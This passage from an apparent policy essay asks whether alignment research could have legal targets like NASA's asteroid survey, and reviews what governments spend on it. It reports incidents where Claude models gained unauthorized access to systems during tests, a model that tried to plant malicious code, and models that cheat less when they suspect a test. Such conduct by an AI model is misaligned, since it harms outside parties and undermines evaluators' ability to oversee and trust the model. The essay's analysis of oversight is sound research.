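Much of NASA's planetary defense plan, published in 2023, lacks numbers like these. The NASA Office of Inspector General used the 90 percent goal as its example of an effective one because it has a measure, a target and a date. Its example of a less effective goal was "increase NASA contributions to international cooperation on NEO preparation". The auditors found little or no way to track progress on four of the plan's eight strategic goals. Officials agreed that many of the goals were ambiguous and were unsure how to measure them. Some offices did not know that the plan gave them a role. Several tasks began with "continue to" and required only routine work that NASA was already doing.

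One of the four goals was to "enhance" the detection and tracking of near-Earth objects. The Survey Act had already given NASA this job with a numerical target, which the new goal left out. A law telling an agency to "advance" alignment research would have the same weakness. A numerical target would not guarantee success, as the missed 2020 deadline shows, but it would make it clear if the agency failed.

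### No agreed estimate of the risk from AI

The most direct target for alignment would be a limit on the risk itself, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of an AI catastrophe each year, but nobody could check whether a country had met it. Recent estimates of the chance of an impact by a 140-meter asteroid differ by a factor of about two. For AI, Ord puts the existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 10, while Chevalier notes that some experts' figures are as low as the odds of a major asteroid impact and calls the probability "subjective and uncertain".

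Astronomers can estimate how often asteroids hit Earth by studying craters and counting the thousands of asteroids that pass by. AI has not yet caused a global catastrophe, so researchers have no record from which to calculate a rate. They can study smaller failures, and Anthropic has done something close to a survey of them. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

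The search found all four known incidents, but it could still have missed others. A search that catches only half of all incidents would find all four one time in 16. The four were also very alike, since all of them happened in tests built by one outside partner, where a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. Finding them again reveals little about how many harder-to-detect incidents the search missed, just as finding four bright asteroids again would reveal little about the number of dark ones.

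### A risk rated in words

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, grades its main claims about misalignment with phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next model explains that, after the incidents, the company raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because it had become less certain. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how far apart those two grades are. When the estimate for 2024 YR4 changed, other astronomers could repeat the calculation.

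In October METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed the report's section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk had probably been low in July. Their main reason was that the models had limited abilities, rather than that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A developer could therefore have met a law requiring it to keep the risk low without making any progress on alignment, and could break that law a few months later with a more capable model.

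Setting a threshold in advance does not always help. In November METR reviewed another section of the report, on AI systems that automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and extensive internal data, so lack of access does not fully explain its doubt. Nobody had similar doubts about whether the estimated chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth had passed 1 percent. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report. A company can change its own policy, but NASA could not change the 140-meter threshold in the Survey Act.

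### Models that suspect a test

An asteroid follows the same orbit whether or not anyone is watching. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests AI models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

There is some evidence that a model can behave differently when it suspects a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, posted on the forum LessWrong by peralice (2026), describes a small experiment using a task on which Claude models were known to cheat. Telling the model in one added line that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 percent to 7 percent. The same line made little difference to the previous version, whose rate went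 from 57 percent to 53 percent. Peralice calls the work very tentative. But if a law had set the limit at 10 percent, Fable 5.2 would have passed with the added line and failed without it.

Astronomers can correct for dark asteroids because they know how much harder these are to detect. To correct a safety test, researchers would need to know how much a model's behavior changes when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic reported that awareness of a test seemed to shape a concrete choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the company for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior.

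Without that estimate, a better score could reflect either improved training or a model's awareness that it is being evaluated. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real developer's software. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explanation applies, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

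A failed test is easier to interpret than a passed one. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the setting is a simulation. A law could therefore block a release over a failed test, but it should not treat a pass as proof of safety.

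Tests and monitoring may also become less informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than expected.

### Targets that stop short of safety

Supporters of a legal target can reply that the Survey Act's target did not measure safety either. It covered finding asteroids, not deflecting them, but it was still useful because an asteroid must be found before it can be deflected. A law on alignment could likewise set a target for money, effort or intermediate results. The examples below are invented.

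| Target | What a law might require | An easy way to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent | $1 billion a year for alignment research | Relabel ordinary product work |
| Independent tests | Two outside evaluations before each release | Choose friendly evaluators and limit their access |
| Methods replicated | Ten methods shown to work on another developer's models | Pick easy methods, or count one method several times |
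| Records searched | A scan of 99 percent of AI agents' activity logs | Use a scan that rarely flags anything |
| Planted faults found | Evaluators catch 90 percent of faults hidden in test models | Plant obvious faults |

Spending is the easiest target to measure but the least informative. NASA's planetary defense budget rose sevenfold between 2014 and 2024, but the part that includes the ground-based search hardly changed. Under a spending target, the whole increase would have counted as progress. Alignment spending is even harder to define because much of the work also improves products. Outside researchers could decide which projects count, though they might favor their own field.

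The value of an independent test depends on what the developer lets the tester see and publish. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review, although it removed nothing. METR had far more access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers.

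Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly because companies would then find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. However, developers can train their models on a published test, and Cotra points out that it is already hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the existing alignment benchmarks. Evaluators could publish each test after using it and keep the next one secret, as examination boards do.

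A count of replicated methods comes closer to the asteroid target, since another team can check whether a method works. An independent panel could list the methods in advance so that developers couldn't choose easy ones. But the count would go out of date. An asteroid found in 1998 still counts toward NASA's total, whereas teams would have to repeat each replication on new models. Anthropic released the two versions of Fable in the cheating experiment about ten weeks apart. Models that recognize tests would also remain a problem.

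Lawmakers may be more interested in incidents. In September 2026, METR's president testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). A legal limit on the number of incidents would discourage companies from looking for them, since Anthropic found its fourth incident only by examining more transcripts. A target for the share of records searched would give companies a reason to look, as the Survey Act did for asteroid searches.

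Planted faults could show whether such a search works, serving the same purpose as the astronomers' invented asteroids. One team would secretly train a fault into a model, and another would try to find it. If evaluators found nine of every ten planted faults, their failure to find any in a real model would be more reassuring. It would still not be conclusive, because accidental faults might be harder to find than planted ones.

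All these targets are less closely tied to safety than the asteroid target was. NASA could estimate how many deaths a survey would prevent, but nobody knows how much ten replicated methods would reduce the risk from AI. Cotra thinks that companies' current safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify, and that researchers first need to produce much more evidence.

A NASA team worked out the 140-meter goal for asteroid surveys in 2003, two years before Congress adopted it. A first law on alignment could fund the same kind of study, with a deadline for proposing a target, and leave the number to a later law. Congress would also need a way to make the agency comply, because NASA's 2007 report left out the recommendation and budget that the Survey Act required.

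## Who would sponsor alignment research in government, and what governments spend now

A law on alignment would need an agency that wanted to carry it out and supporters who would defend the program's budget every year. The asteroid search lacked strong supporters for a long time, but it also had few opponents. Alignment research has richer potential sponsors, but some of them have reasons to avoid learning what it might find.

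### The interests at stake

No industry wanted the asteroid search to fail, because nobody makes money from undiscovered asteroids. Other NASA missions competed with the search for funds, but some organizations gained when it grew, including the laboratory that managed DART.

Alignment research can help AI developers sell their systems, but it can also reveal problems that delay a release. Developers employ most of the experts on the most advanced systems and do much of the alignment research themselves, so a government that wants an independent assessment has to hire some of those experts away. Britain has had some success in recruiting them. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, a web page about its grant program, mentions more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and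 Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, is mainly responsible for this work. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists salaries of about $144,000 to $169,000 for new AI research scientists, far less than the leading companies pay.

Governments want capable AI too, partly because they fear that rivals will get it first. Shulman and Thornley warn that in such a race, whoever most underestimates the danger is the most likely to go ahead. Suppose a new system would bring benefits worth 5 and do harm worth 6, so nobody should release it. Five developers estimate the harm at 4, 5.5, 6, 6.5 and 8. Their average is right, but the developer who estimates 4 releases the system, and that developer also sees the least need for alignment research.

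Even so, developers have much less reason to oppose research than to oppose rules, because a government grant to a university doesn't delay their products and they can use the results. OpenAI gave about £5.6 million to Britain's Alignment Project, and Microsoft also contributed, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). Armies and security agencies could also sponsor alignment research, since they want to use AI systems and need to know that the systems will follow orders.

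Sponsors may want a say in the research. About a fifth of the Alignment Project's money comes from OpenAI, and Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, is one of the project's advisers, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Neither fact means that OpenAI chose the grants, and the other advisers include prominent academics. But a sponsor of alignment research could profit from a reassuring result, which NASA's asteroid searchers never had to worry about.

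### Britain pays for alignment research by name

The clearest example of public spending on alignment is the Alignment Project, which the British government announced in July 2025 with £15 million (about $20 million). By February 2026 the total had grown to more than £27 million (about $36 million). The money went to about 60 projects in eight countries, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Researchers could also get computing time and advice from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute.

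Only part of this money comes from governments, and the UK AI Security Institute does not say how much. The public funders include British, Canadian and Australian bodies, and the private funders include OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several charities. Without OpenAI's contribution, about £21 million remains, and governments gave only part of that.

More than 800 teams from 466 institutions applied, according to Griffin (2026) in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*. About one in 13 got a grant, and the average grant was about £450,000. Funding the rest at that average would have taken roughly another £330 million ($440 million), more than NASA's planetary defense budget. Many of the rejected proposals may not have deserved funding, but a shortage of applicants does not seem to have held the program back.

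It is less clear whether the funding will continue. Capacity and Griffin both reported that a second round would follow in 2026. The institute now says on its page that a similar program that year is unlikely, although it expects to offer other academic grants. A single grant can fund a project, but researchers need continuing support to plan a career.

Other public money supports related work. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British agency for high-risk research, committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a program to develop mathematical guarantees about how AI systems will behave. In 2024 Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute, whose work includes testing as well as research. Both sums cover several years, so they are hard to compare with a single year's budget at NASA.

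### American money goes mainly to testing

The nearest American equivalent of the UK institute is NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Biden administration created as the AI Safety Institute. For fiscal 2026, Congress directed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million on CAISI but with no minimum for the center, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*.

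NIST's budget doesn't list alignment research separately from testing and standards. NIST describes CAISI's work as testing what American and foreign models can do, finding their weaknesses, and studying threats such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Better tests would help alignment researchers judge their methods, but none of these tasks is specifically about making a system pursue what its developers intend.

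The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, may fund more alignment work than its budget shows. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists AI and secure computing among its foundation-wide investments, but not alignment. Congress gave NSF $30 million in 2026 for the National AI Research Resource, which provides researchers and students with computing power and data that some of them may use for alignment research.

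The table compares these programs with NASA's planetary defense budget. The CAISI figure is part of the NIST figure.

| Program | Amount | How much is alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| NASA planetary defense, fiscal 2026 | About $341 million | None |
| NIST's AI work, fiscal 2026 | $56 million | NIST does not say |
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | NIST does not say |
| National AI Research Resource, fiscal 2026 | $30 million | Depends on its users |
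| UK Alignment Project, first round | Over £27 million (about $36 million), partly private | All of it |

Planetary defense receives about six times as much as all of NIST's AI work, and 34 times as much as CAISI. But without NEO Surveyor, NASA's program gets about $41 million, slightly more than the Alignment Project awarded in its first round. NASA expects its planetary defense budget to fall to $81 million in 2028. The White House has requested $73 million for NIST's AI work in 2027. If Congress approves that amount and keeps it steady, the two budgets will be almost the same size in 2028.

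### Whether the 2026 budgets cut spending on AI risk

In September 2025, Chevalier wrote that Congress and the President had maintained planetary defense spending in the 2026 budgets "while reducing expenditures on AI risk". She gave no source for the claim about AI risk spending.

Congress had not yet passed a 2026 budget for NASA or NIST, so Chevalier must have been referring to proposals. The White House had asked for a $325 million cut to NIST, according to the news site MeriTalk. It requested $707 million (NIST, 2025) for the account that includes AI research, down from $857 million in 2025. But a House subcommittee had rejected the cut and proposed raising NIST's total budget by nearly $123 million.

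The law that President Trump signed in January 2026 supports only half of the statement. Planetary defense funding probably grew from about $300 million to $341 million. NIST's AI budget also grew, from $51 million to $56 million, while funding for its other laboratory programs fell by about 2 percent overall.

Chevalier may have been right about the work under way in 2025. NIST committed only $38 million of its $51 million for AI that year. It expects to commit $70 million in 2026, more than Congress provided for the year, because it can use money left over from earlier years.

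NIST's AI budget is also an imperfect measure of spending on AI risk, because it includes work that has little to do with catastrophes and leaves out other agencies' spending. Unlike NEO Surveyor, American alignment research has no budget line of its own, so a cut to it would be hard to spot. A separate line would help supporters of the research even if it started small.

### Most of the argument is about winning

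The White House's 2027 request would cut NIST's budget by more than half, from $1.85 billion to $854 million. Much of the reduction comes from dropping local projects that members of Congress had added, but the laboratories would lose money too. The only program increase in the request is $16 million for CAISI, which would raise the center's budget from $11 million to $27 million. Gates and Szakal (2026) put the new total at $28 million in *NIST Budget Update*, apparently because they included an inflation adjustment.

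The White House had also spared planetary defense from its proposed cuts to NASA science. But NIST justified the CAISI increase to Congress by saying that the money would speed up innovation and promote America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", rather than by citing the danger of AI systems that ignore their developers.

Other supporters of the spending make similar arguments. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of the House asked for full funding of NIST's work on AI, including testing and interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), to maintain the country's edge. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* also presents AI research as a way to make the country more competitive. The UK government made a version of this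 argument for alignment itself, saying that solving it would remove lack of trust as a major obstacle to using AI and help Britain stay ahead.

This fits Dreier's view of the asteroid funding, though an official worried about dangerous AI might talk about competition because it persuades more people. A program funded on that argument may have trouble later if its research gives the country a reason to slow down.

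CAISI has support in both Congress and the White House. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop (2026) reported. In June the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

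The bill would authorize $20 million a year through 2032, which is less than the White House has requested for 2027. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called the sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody knew how much CAISI would need. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit on hiring technical experts. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, also wanted more money but did not want to endanger the bill. CAISI's supporters have no study like NASA's from 2003, which estimated the cost of the asteroid survey.

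### NIST as a host

CAISI's test reports are much less useful if models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Alignment research could solve this problem by finding ways to detect or prevent that behavior, which would help CAISI do its existing job and help anyone trying to find out whether an alignment method works.

The center might also distort the research, judging by NIST's plans. NIST proposes to judge the expansion by the number of reports it publishes on its tests of the most advanced models. It expects to publish eight in 2027 with the extra money and four without it, or $4 million for each additional report, though the money would pay for other work too. This measure would not count the work of a scientist who spent three years on a difficult alignment problem.

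The center's work also depends on the administration's political aims. About $5 million of the increase would pay for research and published evaluations that promote AI that "protects free speech and American values", and another administration could want something different. CAISI would also spend part of its money analyzing Chinese models. This could reveal dangers that affect everyone, but Chinese developers might be reluctant to take advice from an agency whose stated purpose is to help American companies beat them.

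### Defense and cybersecurity

The armed forces have far more money than any civilian science agency. The Senate Appropriations Committee has recommended about $1.07 trillion for 2027 (*Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*). Just 0.1 percent of that would be more than $1 billion, slightly above the yearly amount Shulman and Thornley propose for AI.

Military commanders also need AI that follows instructions, because a drone that misunderstands an order could kill the wrong people. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed that DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, lead a program on interpreting and controlling AI systems. The plan noted that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense. It included no money for the program, which only Congress can appropriate.

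The main danger of housing alignment research in the military is secrecy. A defense agency might not want foreign developers to have a method that made American weapons more dependable. DARPA funds a lot of open university research, so a program there would not have to be secret. But even an open program might focus more on making systems obey their commanders than on whether a very capable system could deceive them.

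Cybersecurity agencies have to stop AI agents from breaking into computers, whether or not a person told the agents to do it. Methods for limiting what an untrusted agent can do would help with this and could also contain a badly aligned system. But a cybersecurity agency might focus mostly on human attackers and software flaws, and treat a model's own goals as outside its responsibility.

The most obvious American host, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also faces a budget cut and has lost staff. The White House proposed cutting its 2027 budget by $707 million and moving money from cybersecurity toward AI, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026). MeriTalk reported that CISA already had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025. The White House said the cut would return the agency to its "core mission",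 so CISA officials could easily dismiss alignment research as a distraction.

### Science agencies

NSF has fewer reasons to keep the research secret or aim it at a particular enemy, and the scientists it pays usually publish their results. Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion for 2026, and 1 percent of that would be more than twice what the Alignment Project awarded. But the White House tried to cut NSF's budget for that year by 57 percent, so the agency may be wary of new commitments. University researchers also have less computing power than companies and less access to the most advanced models. The National AI Research Resource only partly makes up for this.

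Alignment researchers might do better to attach their work to the U.S. government's plans for using AI in science. In July 2026 the government pledged $5 billion for this, even though total federal research funding was due to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The pledge, which may cover more than one year, is about 140 times what the Alignment Project awarded.

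Scientists who use AI systems to run experiments or analyze data need to know that the systems are not inventing results or skipping steps without reporting it. Alignment researchers study such failures, and a small share of the $5 billion would pay for a lot of their work. The agencies would probably favor research on mistakes that scientists already encounter over research on future systems that might hide their intentions.
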